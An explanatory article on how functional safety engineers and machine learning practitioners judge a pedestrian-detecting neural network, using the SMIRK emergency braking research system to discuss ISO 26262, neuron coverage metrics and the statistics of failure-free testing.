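# When functional safety engineers met machine learning practitioners

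## How does each profession decide that a system is good enough?

Functional safety engineering deals with the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and software systems responding correctly to their inputs. Examples include the pressure switch that shuts down a reactor and the computer that decides when a car brakes. The international standard IEC 61508 codifies its methods for industry in general, and its offshoot ISO 26262 does so for road vehicles. Machine learning is a way of making software for tasks whose rules nobody can write out. The developer collects examples, and a training procedure adjusts a general-purpose mathematical function until it reproduces them. For camera images, that function is usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers.

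The two fields had limited contact until carmakers began using neural networks to recognise pedestrians, vehicles and lanes in camera images. The same component then had to satisfy both professions. Safety engineers trust a system when they can trace each behaviour to a written requirement and check it against that requirement. Machine learning practitioners improve a model by trial and error, and trust it when it scores well on data not used to train it.

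Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians illustrates both methods. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a small system of this type that a Swedish group of research institutes and engineering companies built in a driving simulator. The group published SMIRK's code, data and safety documents, and warns against ever using it in a real car.

In SMIRK, a radar finds an object ahead, and a few lines of ordinary code estimate the time to collision from the distance and the closing speed. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network that detects people. A second network rejects images that are unlike the training images, and a set of hand-written rules rejects implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the first network detects a person and nothing is rejected, the car brakes at full force. SMIRK's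 operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, is narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

### Where the safety standards came from

Before the 1980s, engineers built the logic of industrial safety systems out of relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many of those engineers doubted that the new devices belonged in safety systems. According to Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, lecture material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, they objected that software was harder to inspect than wiring, that its faults could stay hidden for years until a rare condition triggered them, and that anyone could change it too easily. IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and revised in 2010, set conditions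 for using software in safety systems. The standard is generic, and committees in separate industries adapt it to their own equipment.

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation. The first edition, of 2011, covered passenger cars. The second, of 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles.

### From hazard to safety goal

An ISO 26262 project begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers ask how the system could misbehave, in which driving situations, and who would get hurt. The SMIRK partners identified two hazards in a workshop. The system might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for no good reason (ghost braking).

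The team then rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the misbehaviour would matter. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that drivers can hardly prevent the harm. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which grades the required rigour from A to D, with D the strictest. If all three ratings are at least 1, adding the numbers gives the same result as the table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough.

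Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian to be very severe but easy to control, since the driver can still brake. They judged ghost braking to be somewhat less severe but almost impossible to control. If both situations have an exposure rating of E4, a missed pedestrian gets S3 and C1, which makes ASIL B. Ghost braking gets S2 and C3, which makes ASIL C, or ASIL D if the team thinks a fatal crash is likely enough for S3. Needless braking can therefore require more rigour than a failure to brake, because the ratings assume an attentive driver, who can compensate for a failure to brake much more easily than for sudden, unwanted braking.

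For each hazard, the team writes a safety goal, a top-level requirement that would prevent the harm. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes how the hazard's ASIL grade passes to the safety goal and then to every requirement engineers derive from it. SMIRK's two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for one who isn't there, share one top-level requirement, that the car must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

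### Down and up the V

Development then follows the V-model, which engineers draw as the letter V. They work down the left arm, refining the safety goal into software requirements, the requirements into an architecture, and the architecture into units small enough for one person to program. They write the code at the bottom, then work up the right arm, testing the units, the assembled parts, and finally the whole system. Each level of testing corresponds to a level of specification on the left arm.

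The time-to-collision code shows how hand-written software can be checked. Its specification is a formula and a four-second threshold. A unit test feeds in an object 30 metres away with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and the code must raise the alert because the time to collision is only three seconds. At 50 metres and the same speed, it must not raise the alert. A reviewer can read the code line by line and see why it produces each result.

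To test the whole system, the SMIRK team listed the things that could vary in a pedestrian encounter, such as the walker's speed, angle and starting point and the car's speed. They counted 2,430 combinations and picked 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values. Another 13 scenarios put spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in the road to provoke ghost braking. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape. In two scenarios the car still hit the pedestrian. One pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the other ran at the car from 20 metres away while the car was travelling at 16 metres per second. Both tests count as passes because the requirement concerns when braking starts.

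Those two collisions show why safety engineers keep verification and validation separate. Verification checks a product against its specification, which SMIRK met. Validation checks that the specified product is safe and suitable in real use, including whether braking four seconds ahead is enough.

The V depends on traceability, a documented link from each hazard to a requirement, to the part that implements it, and to the test that checks it. An engineer can then start from any line of the specification and find its reason and its test. SMIRK extends this traceability to the data with a table that has twelve requirements on the learned component along one side and nineteen requirements on the images along the other. For instance, the limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres is linked to a requirement that the images show every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain.

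People outside the project then carry out an independent assessment. As Lundteigen describes it, one or two assessors prepare for a few days, spot-check the main documents and question the staff for a day or two. They check whether the methods suit the standard and whether the team has overlooked anything. Under ISO 26262, the assessor of an ASIL D product must be independent of the department that develops it, in management, resources and release authority.

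The end product of this work is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Safety engineers cite the test reports and reviews as evidence and explain why that evidence is enough.

### Failure rates for hardware, rules of work for software

Much of the later dispute over neural networks stems from how the standards treat two kinds of failure. A random failure happens when hardware wears out or breaks by chance. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Under the IEC 61508 definition, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documents can remove a systematic failure. Replacing a dead radar chip with an identical new one gets the car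 working again, but replacing the computer with an identical one won't fix a time-to-collision formula that the programmer got wrong.

Engineers know roughly how often each kind of component fails at random, so they can calculate a failure rate for the whole circuit. IEC 61508 therefore sets numerical limits for its four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. At SIL 1, a function in frequent or continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. Each further level cuts the permitted rate by a factor of ten, down to less than once in 100 million hours at SIL 4. ISO 26262 has comparable targets for hardware, and its target at ASIL D is also less than one failure in 100 million hours.

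The standards set no such rate for mistakes in software. They prescribe how people should work, with more and stricter measures at higher levels. In the IEC 61508 tables that Lundteigen reproduces, automated checking of error-prone programming constructs carries no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2. At SIL 3 and 4 it is "highly recommended", which in practice means that a team must justify leaving it out. In the ISO 26262 table on error handling that Salay and colleagues reproduce, an ASIL C component should degrade gracefully when something goes wrong, and an ASIL D component should also have an independent parallel channel.

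According to Lundteigen, engineers aim to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the target failure rate. They infer from the rigour of their work that they have succeeded. "ASIL D software" therefore means software that a team wrote, reviewed and tested under the strictest set of rules. The label does not indicate a measured failure rate.

### Training and scoring the detector

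The SMIRK team trained a network to recognize pedestrians from simulated images instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. It used YOLOv5s, a public network design with 191 layers and about 7.5 million adjustable parameters. To produce the images, scripts moved eight human figures across and along a simulated road at set speeds, angles and distances in 4,928 scenarios, and the simulator recorded the person's position in every frame.

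Training is a loop. The network looks at an image and puts out a probability $p$ that a pedestrian is there. A loss function turns the mistake into a number. SMIRK's is binary cross-entropy,

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 if there is a pedestrian and 0 if there is none. If a person is present and the network says 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it says 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program then works out which way to nudge each of the 7.5 million numbers so that the loss falls a little, nudges them, and moves on to the next small batch of images. SMIRK's network went through its training images ten times.

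A network can reduce its loss by memorising the pictures it trains on, so practitioners split the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network and the validation set to make choices during development. For SMIRK, they used the validation set to choose how confident the network must be before it reports a person (0.448 on a scale from 0 to 1). They don't use the test set until the end. Using a validation set to tune a network has little to do with what safety engineers call validation.

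The SMIRK team kept two test sets, one for the developers and one for engineers from another company who had not helped build the network. They also split the data by human figure. The team trained the network on two men and a woman, and the independent engineers tested it on a different woman, a construction worker and a child.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the reasoning behind this holdout method. The average error on the test set,

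$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f(x), y),$$

estimates the error that the model $f$ would make on average over endless new examples from the same source. Here $D$ is the test set and $\ell$ measures the mistake on one example. Three conditions are sufficient for the estimate to hold: the test data had no influence on the model, the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there are enough of them.

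Machine learning practitioners measure an error rate, which the safety standards lack for software. That rate will almost never be zero, and Salay and colleagues advise designers to assume that a learned component will fail occasionally. Such failures don't fit comfortably into either of the safety engineers' categories, systematic or random. A fixed network repeats its mistake when shown the same image, as a systematic fault would, but its developers report mistakes as a rate, as hardware engineers do for chip failures.

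The network draws a box around each pedestrian it reports, and the test divides the area this box shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. In SMIRK's tests, a ratio of at least 0.5 counts as a hit. Precision is the share of reported pedestrians that are hits, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that the network reports. Within 80 metres, the independent test produced 151,976 hits, 330 false reports and 210 misses, which gives a precision of 99.78% and a recall of 99.86%. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and SMIRK's detector reached 0.9945.

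These scores are easy to misread. If the network detects a real pedestrian but draws the box much too small, the test counts the detection as a false positive, even though braking would be correct. Borg and colleagues list this among their main lessons and think that project teams need training to interpret such results.

### Benchmarks and the reward for speed

A score means more when other people have tried the same test. A benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring rule that developers use to compare models, usually with a public leaderboard. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had spent decades funding grand promises about machine translation and vision with no good way to measure progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became the Common Task Framework, in which developers build models with public data and the models are judged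 on unseen data.

The arrangement also sped up the work. *More than Marketing?* (2024) cites the speech researcher Kenneth Church, who observed that easy, frequent scoring let researchers improve their results step by step instead of waiting for an occasional formal evaluation. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that this cycle of scoring and improvement explains the field's rapid progress better than any one invention, such as deep learning. When researchers share their data and code and compete on a common task, each contribution is reduced to a single number, and anybody can reproduce the result, tweak the work and try to beat the score. Donoho is an enthusiast and probably underrates the inventions, but his description of daily life in the field is hard to dispute.

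Careers also came to depend on benchmark scores. Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), observe that when only record accuracy earns a high-status publication, a researcher's safest choice is "incrementally advancing proven methods". A new model is good enough to publish when it beats the old one, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether either is good enough to brake a car.

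Safety engineers, by contrast, are wary of change. Lundteigen says that a proposed change to a safety system in operation, even a software update or a new threshold, goes through a formal review to find any reason not to go ahead.

### What each side would hand over

Suppose a car company asks each profession for its evidence on the pedestrian detector. The safety engineer provides the hazard analysis and the ASIL, the software requirements and architecture, the review records, the unit and system test reports, a table that traces each requirement to its test, the hardware failure-rate calculation, and the independent assessor's findings. A safety case connects these documents in a single argument. The evidence has to include a detection rate only if the requirements specify one.

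The machine learning practitioner hands over the trained network (a file of about 14 megabytes in SMIRK's case), the data and how the team split it, the training code and log, and the scores on the held-out images. A careful practitioner includes separate scores for children, running figures and people half out of the frame. A comparison with earlier detectors shows that the new one is better.

SMIRK's developers had to produce both folders. They followed AMLAS, a University of York guide to writing safety cases for learned components, which prescribes 34 separate documents. They also set limits for the scores in advance, which turned the scores into requirements. The 93% in the first row of the table below came from a worked example in the guide, and the team then checked it in its own trials. The table shows the independent engineers' results for the detector alone and for the detector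 combined with the second network, which rejects unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit in the specification | Detector alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False reports per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

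On its own, the detector made too many false reports. Adding the second network fixed this, but the system then missed many more pedestrians, though still within the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, but the last row is less clear. Their specification allows at most 1% of five-frame runs to contain more than one miss, while their results section uses a limit of 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

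## Which parts of ISO 26262 could a trained network not satisfy?

In 2012, soon after the first edition of ISO 26262 appeared, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues from the inspection company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch described a gap in the standard in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. Anti-lock brakes and stability control rely on physical models of the car that are complete enough for engineers to derive a full specification and check the product against it. But a system that reacts to its surroundings has to interpret sensor signals and predict what other road users will do, and for that developers may have only samples, such as thousands of hours of labelled video.

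Somebody then has to generalise from the samples, either by machine learning or by tuning parameters by hand. This happens after the team has chosen the design and written much of the code. The V-model assumes the opposite order, so that correct code implies that the car meets the safety goal. If the samples are the only specification, the code can be correct without the car meeting that goal.

Car safety already relied on incomplete models. Airbag designers, for example, treat a certain acceleration as a sign of an accident. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag went off, and an accident followed. But engineers can study such a threshold in advance and estimate how often it will be wrong. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a model that doesn't exist until training ends.

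### Tracing "detect pedestrians" down the V

SMIRK, the emergency braking system described above, shows where the chain of requirements breaks. The trace leads from the hazard of a missed pedestrian to the top-level braking requirement, then splits between the time-to-collision code and the camera software. Engineers can easily refine the time-to-collision requirement into a formula and a threshold.

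Engineers can refine the camera requirement only a little further, for example into "report every pedestrian within 80 metres". At the next level they would have to specify which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, which nobody can do. Programmers instead supply a general-purpose network and a training loop, and the same code could learn to find traffic cones. Module tests can show that this code calculates correctly. Spanfelner and colleagues accept that engineers must check that "neurons behave like neurons", but such checks don't show whether the network meets the safety goal.

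A requirement on the training data can replace part of the missing link. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) proposed adding such requirements to ISO 26262, so that the data would include more examples of riskier situations. A reviewer can then work from the hazard to a list of the kinds of pedestrians the images must show, and count how often each appears. The reviewer can thus discover that wheelchair users are missing before anyone trains the network.

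A data requirement specifies what goes into training but not what the network does afterwards. The time-to-collision formula gives the right answer for every distance and speed, including untested ones, while a set of images gives it only for those images. A team could meet every data requirement, with no broken link in its traceability table, and still have a network that misses a child in an unusual raincoat.

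Trained networks also conflict with the standard's approach to unit testing. ISO 26262 expects unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki conclude that at every ASIL each failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment. SMIRK's detector made hundreds of errors in its independent test. The standard tolerates a very low failure rate in hardware, but ordinary software is different because programmers can correct it for any input known to fail. A network's developers can add the failed image to the training data and retrain, but this produces a different network, which may fail on other images.

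Spanfelner and colleagues wanted to treat these shortcomings as engineers treat hardware failures. The developer would list the factors that confuse the sensor, test the system on enough real data for statistical confidence, and compare the estimated rate of safety-goal violations with an agreed limit. After release, the manufacturer would keep watching for violations on the road. In one of their examples, a radar-only emergency brake mistakes a drinks can or a manhole cover for a car. The developer could estimate how often a can lies at the critical angle and distance, or run the finished system on a large dataset and count its errors.

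Another approach was to leave the difficult software uncertified and rely on a simpler component for safety. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, suggested separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions in a monitor/actuator pair. They still saw significant challenges in certifying the complex algorithms, but thought that a suitable architecture would let engineers use existing software safety methods. How much this helps depends on what the monitor can sense independently of the network. If it only checks the network's output, it can reject an implausible detection, such as a pedestrian in mid-air, but it can't notice a pedestrian the network missed.

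### Five problems, and a count of the techniques

In their 2017 analysis, Salay and colleagues reviewed all ten parts of the 2011 edition and found five areas where a learned component needs different treatment from ordinary software. One is the use of a training set in place of a specification. Another is architecture, where they advised against having one network do the whole driving task.

The hazard analysis was a third area, because ISO 26262 limits hazards to harm from malfunctions. A driver who trusts a good assistance system may stop watching the road, which is dangerous even though nothing has malfunctioned. If SMIRK's driver has stopped paying attention, the controllability of a missed pedestrian could also go from C1 to C3, which would raise the failure from ASIL B to ASIL D. Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition of hazard, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, later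 covered harm that occurs without a malfunction.

They were less worried about faults and failure modes. A learned component can have faults that ordinary software lacks, such as a poor network layout or bad training data. These faults all lead to a wrong output for some input, as most software faults do, so the existing failure analysis still works. But they wanted the standard to require fault-finding tools made for machine learning.

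The fifth area was the list of software techniques in Part 6 of the standard. Salay and colleagues counted 75, of which 34 apply to individual units and the rest to the architecture. They assumed that people would still program the architecture and that a network would replace only a unit, and they sorted the unit-level techniques into three classes:

| Class | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as it stands | Mostly black-box methods, which ignore how the unit works inside | Testing at boundary values |
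| Usable after adaptation | The purpose carries over but the method does not | A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together |
| Not applicable | The technique concerns program code | Never using one variable name for two purposes |

A few methods that look inside the unit are also usable. For example, a tester can inject faults by breaking links in a network or changing its weights at random to see what happens. About 40% of the techniques did not apply, regardless of how strongly the standard recommends them. Ten of the 34 techniques (29%) are rules for writing source code, such as limiting pointers and avoiding recursion, so they probably account for most of those that did not apply.

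The percentage is a rough guide, because it gives a ban on recursion the same weight as formal verification. Salay and colleagues also found that, among the techniques the standard highly recommends, those usable for a network belong mostly to the lower ASILs. They don't explain why, but perhaps the standard highly recommends only a few techniques at the lower levels, many of them black-box tests, and at the higher levels adds methods that examine the code itself.

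They proposed defining techniques by purpose. For example, the standard could call for an accepted technique that makes the implementation clearer, instead of forbidding the reuse of variable names. Few such techniques existed for networks, and Salay and Czarnecki said a year later that the field had hardly any documented best practices.

The 2018 report went through every software requirement in Part 6 and counted 83 methods. The extra eight match the eight topics for coding guidelines in the standard's first table. Salay and Czarnecki also asked what makes the methods unusable. They considered two obstacles, the lack of a specification and the difficulty of reading a trained model. For each ASIL $a$ they calculated a score,

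$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)},$$

where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ still works and 0 if it doesn't, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The averages over the four ASILs were:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

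A pedestrian network has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation, and the report does not score that case. But any method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 49% to 52% of the testing methods remain usable. The scores barely differ between ASILs, which casts some doubt on the idea that the higher levels are much harder for a network to meet. However, the two studies measured different things, and the 2018 scores leave out the coding rules.

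### Can anyone specify a pedestrian?

Salay and colleagues raised the possibility that perception cannot be fully specified, even in principle. They cite psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture categories like "pedestrian" and that examples are also needed. If so, machine learning may be the only way to build such a function, and a standard that requires a complete specification excludes the function altogether.

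The claim should be narrower, because "identify pedestrians" is already a clear requirement at the level of the vehicle, and the 2017 paper accepts that engineers can trace it to a hazard. The difficulty is in restating that requirement in terms of pixels. The psychological evidence doesn't prove that this is impossible, but a safety engineer needs an actual pixel-level requirement to work with.

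Salay and Czarnecki's answer was the partial specification, a rule that every input and output must obey even though it doesn't settle every case. A necessary condition identifies things that are definitely not pedestrians, such as anything eight feet tall or more. A sufficient condition identifies things that definitely are, such as a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. Another kind of rule, an invariant, describes changes to the image that must not affect the answer. If $F$ is the detector and $g$ adds snow to an image $I$, then

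$$F(g(I)) = F(I).$$

One such rule covers an unlimited number of images, which no dataset can do. Developers can use the rule to generate training images, to test the finished network, and to build a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the network in operation and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong.

The rules are less reliable than they look. A shop-window mannequin also satisfies the rule that a pedestrian has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. To apply that rule, software must first find a leg, and "leg" is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem and suggest describing the body with a jointed wire-frame model, which developers would still partly train from examples. The height rule is easier to apply, but it doesn't exclude bins, bushes and traffic cones, so the network must still distinguish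 them from pedestrians.

They also proposed a decision gate at the start of a project. If the team can specify a requirement completely, it must program the function rather than train it. Sometimes a stricter requirement makes a complete specification possible. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be specified completely, but "detect all obstacles within 10 metres", which include pedestrians, can. Ordinary signal processing on radar or lidar (a laser scanner) can then do the job.

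In SMIRK, an obstacle detector would satisfy only half of the requirement, because it would also brake for the cones and pyramids used in the ghost-braking tests. SMIRK uses the network to tell people from cones, which none of the partial specifications does reliably.

Input coverage can do some of the remaining work. The team lists the characteristics that matter, such as lighting, posture and distance, divides each into ranges, and collects images for the combinations. Software testers have long done the same for programs with too many possible inputs to test them all. This works only for characteristics that somebody thought of. For the rest, Salay and Czarnecki suggest simulating rare events, or running two driving systems side by side and studying the moments when they disagree. They admit it is less clear how to handle cases nobody has foreseen.

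### Reviewing code and exercising branches

The ISO 26262 rules for source code prevent coding mistakes and help a reviewer follow the program. They remain useful for the code that runs a network, but a careful reviewer could approve every line of that code without knowing what the network has learned. SMIRK's detector stores what it has learned about pedestrians in about 7.5 million numbers, and no reviewer can say what any one of them is for. Salay and Czarnecki note that every reviewer is an expert on pedestrians and could recognise bad logic in a readable model even without a specification. They proposed that teams choose the most readable type of model that can do the job, and justify any other choice in the safety case.

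Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests exercise. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a car brakes if the network detects a person and no check rejects the detection. Two tests are enough for branch coverage, one in which the car brakes and one in which it doesn't. MC/DC needs three: one in which the car brakes, one in which only the missing detection prevents braking, and one in which only a rejection prevents it.

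These coverage measures help engineers because each branch in the code should exist for a reason. If no test reaches a branch, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement calls for. Under ISO 26262, engineers use the measures to judge whether the tests are complete and to show that the code has no unintended functionality.

In a typical network, every image passes through the same additions and multiplications, and only the numbers differ between an image of a person and one of an empty road. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage in most of the systems tested.

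### Counting active neurons

Pei and Cao's group proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a small calculating unit that combines its inputs into one output number. It counts as covered if at least one test input pushes that output above a threshold $t$. For a set of tests $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}.$$

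A single input executed all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons, so the new measure, neuron coverage, could at least increase with further tests.

DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and an unlabelled image. It changes the image step by step so that one network starts to disagree with the others and inactive neurons become active. The disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so people don't have to label the image. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons. One steering network from the chipmaker Nvidia correctly turned left for one image but turned right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version of it.

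DeepXplore finds errors, but neuron coverage may not be the reason. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the errors attributed to high coverage were more likely found through the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. High coverage is also easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and adds that errors still turned up after coverage had reached 100%.

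Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold, which the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, where the same network and input produce 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

They also ran the largest of these experiments. They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial images to also raise neuron coverage, and applied them to eight networks for recognising digits, classifying photographs and steering a car. This gave 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors exposed, and 33 were negative, so higher coverage was not a reliable sign of a better test suite. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with negative correlations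 in 44 of 64 results.

This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence about coverage as a check on photographs from real roads, because the experiment used altered images and counted an error whenever the alteration fooled the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call the measure useless, and they note that ordinary code coverage may be a poor predictor of how many bugs a test suite finds. Even so, an unexecuted branch gives a safety engineer something to investigate, since somebody wrote it for a purpose. An inactive neuron has no requirement attached to it, so the engineer doesn't know whether a test is missing or which one it would be.

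Researchers tried finer measures. One, described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into sections and counts how many of those sections the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) includes a version of MC/DC for networks.

A 2023 criterion called Neural Coverage (NLC) drops thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the NLC score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors avoided this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but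 then the score depends on the order in which the tests run. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

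## Can benchmark scores or test miles replace verification?

Engineers can measure how often a neural network fails even if they cannot specify what counts as a pedestrian, interpret the network's weights or tell when they have tested it enough. Machine learning practitioners measure failures on a test set, and a car company can measure them on the road. Safety engineers do not object in principle, since they rely on measured failure rates for hardware. But they require rates so low that few tests are long enough to confirm them.

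### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system has the same probability $p$ of failing in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out any $p$ that would make such a clean record very unlikely, by convention less than 5% likely. The largest $p$ that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

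When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. If there are zero failures in $n$ trials, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A trial can be an image, an hour or a mile.

The ASIL D target for hardware is less than one failure in 100 million hours. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, a team would need 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years in a single car.

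In 1993 Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA for systems such as flight controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a system must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testers running ten copies day and night would wait 114,155 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. The calculation was for ordinary hand-written software, so the problem is older than neural networks in cars.

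According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing should put the probability of another $t$ failure-free hours at $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. To have the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, they would need either to observe a billion first or to have strong reasons for confidence before the test begins.

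Safety engineers would offer their specifications and reviews as reasons to believe that software is reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini also doubted this evidence, because there was little data on how often any development method produces software with very low failure rates. By their argument, neither safety engineers nor machine learning practitioners can justify a figure like one failure in 100 million hours for complex software.

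In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the statistics to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A real fleet will have some failures, and then the distances grow:

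| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is at most the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A true improvement of 20% over human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

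The last row gives the miles needed for an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Detecting an improvement in injuries or crashes takes far fewer miles, and a large fleet can drive that many.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, from RAND, Volvo and the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, because about 99 deaths would be expected over that distance. It doesn't affect the figure of 275 million, which comes from the exact formula. It matters for a fleet that is far safer than human drivers and has only a handful of deaths to count.

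### From missed frames to missed pedestrians

A benchmark score must be converted before it can be compared with a rate per hour. For example, a network that runs at 10 frames a second processes 36,000 frames an hour. If a pedestrian is always in view and the network misses them in 1% of frames, that is 360 missed detections an hour.

Most of those misses are harmless, because the software gets another look a tenth of a second later. Let the dangerous event be five misses in a row, which delays braking by half a second. If the errors were independent, the chance of five in a row starting at any given frame would be $0.01^5$, and the hourly rate would be

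$$36{,}000 \times 0.01^5 = 3.6\times 10^{-6},$$

or 3.6 times in a million hours. That is within the limit for SIL 1. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% would reduce the figure to 3.6 in 100 billion hours, far better than SIL 4 requires. On this reasoning, a good benchmark score would nearly settle the matter.

But the errors aren't independent, because a tenth of a second later the same person is still wearing the same coat in bad light, half hidden by the same van. Suppose 99% of the frames show easy pedestrians, whom the network misses 0.5% of the time, and 1% show hard ones, whom it misses half the time. The overall miss rate is still about 1%, but the hard frames alone produce $36{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.5^5$, or about 11, runs of five misses an hour. That is roughly three million times as many as with independent errors. Both kinds of network would get the same recall on a benchmark,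 because recall ignores the order in which misses occur. SMIRK's developers were right to set a separate limit on misses within five-frame runs.

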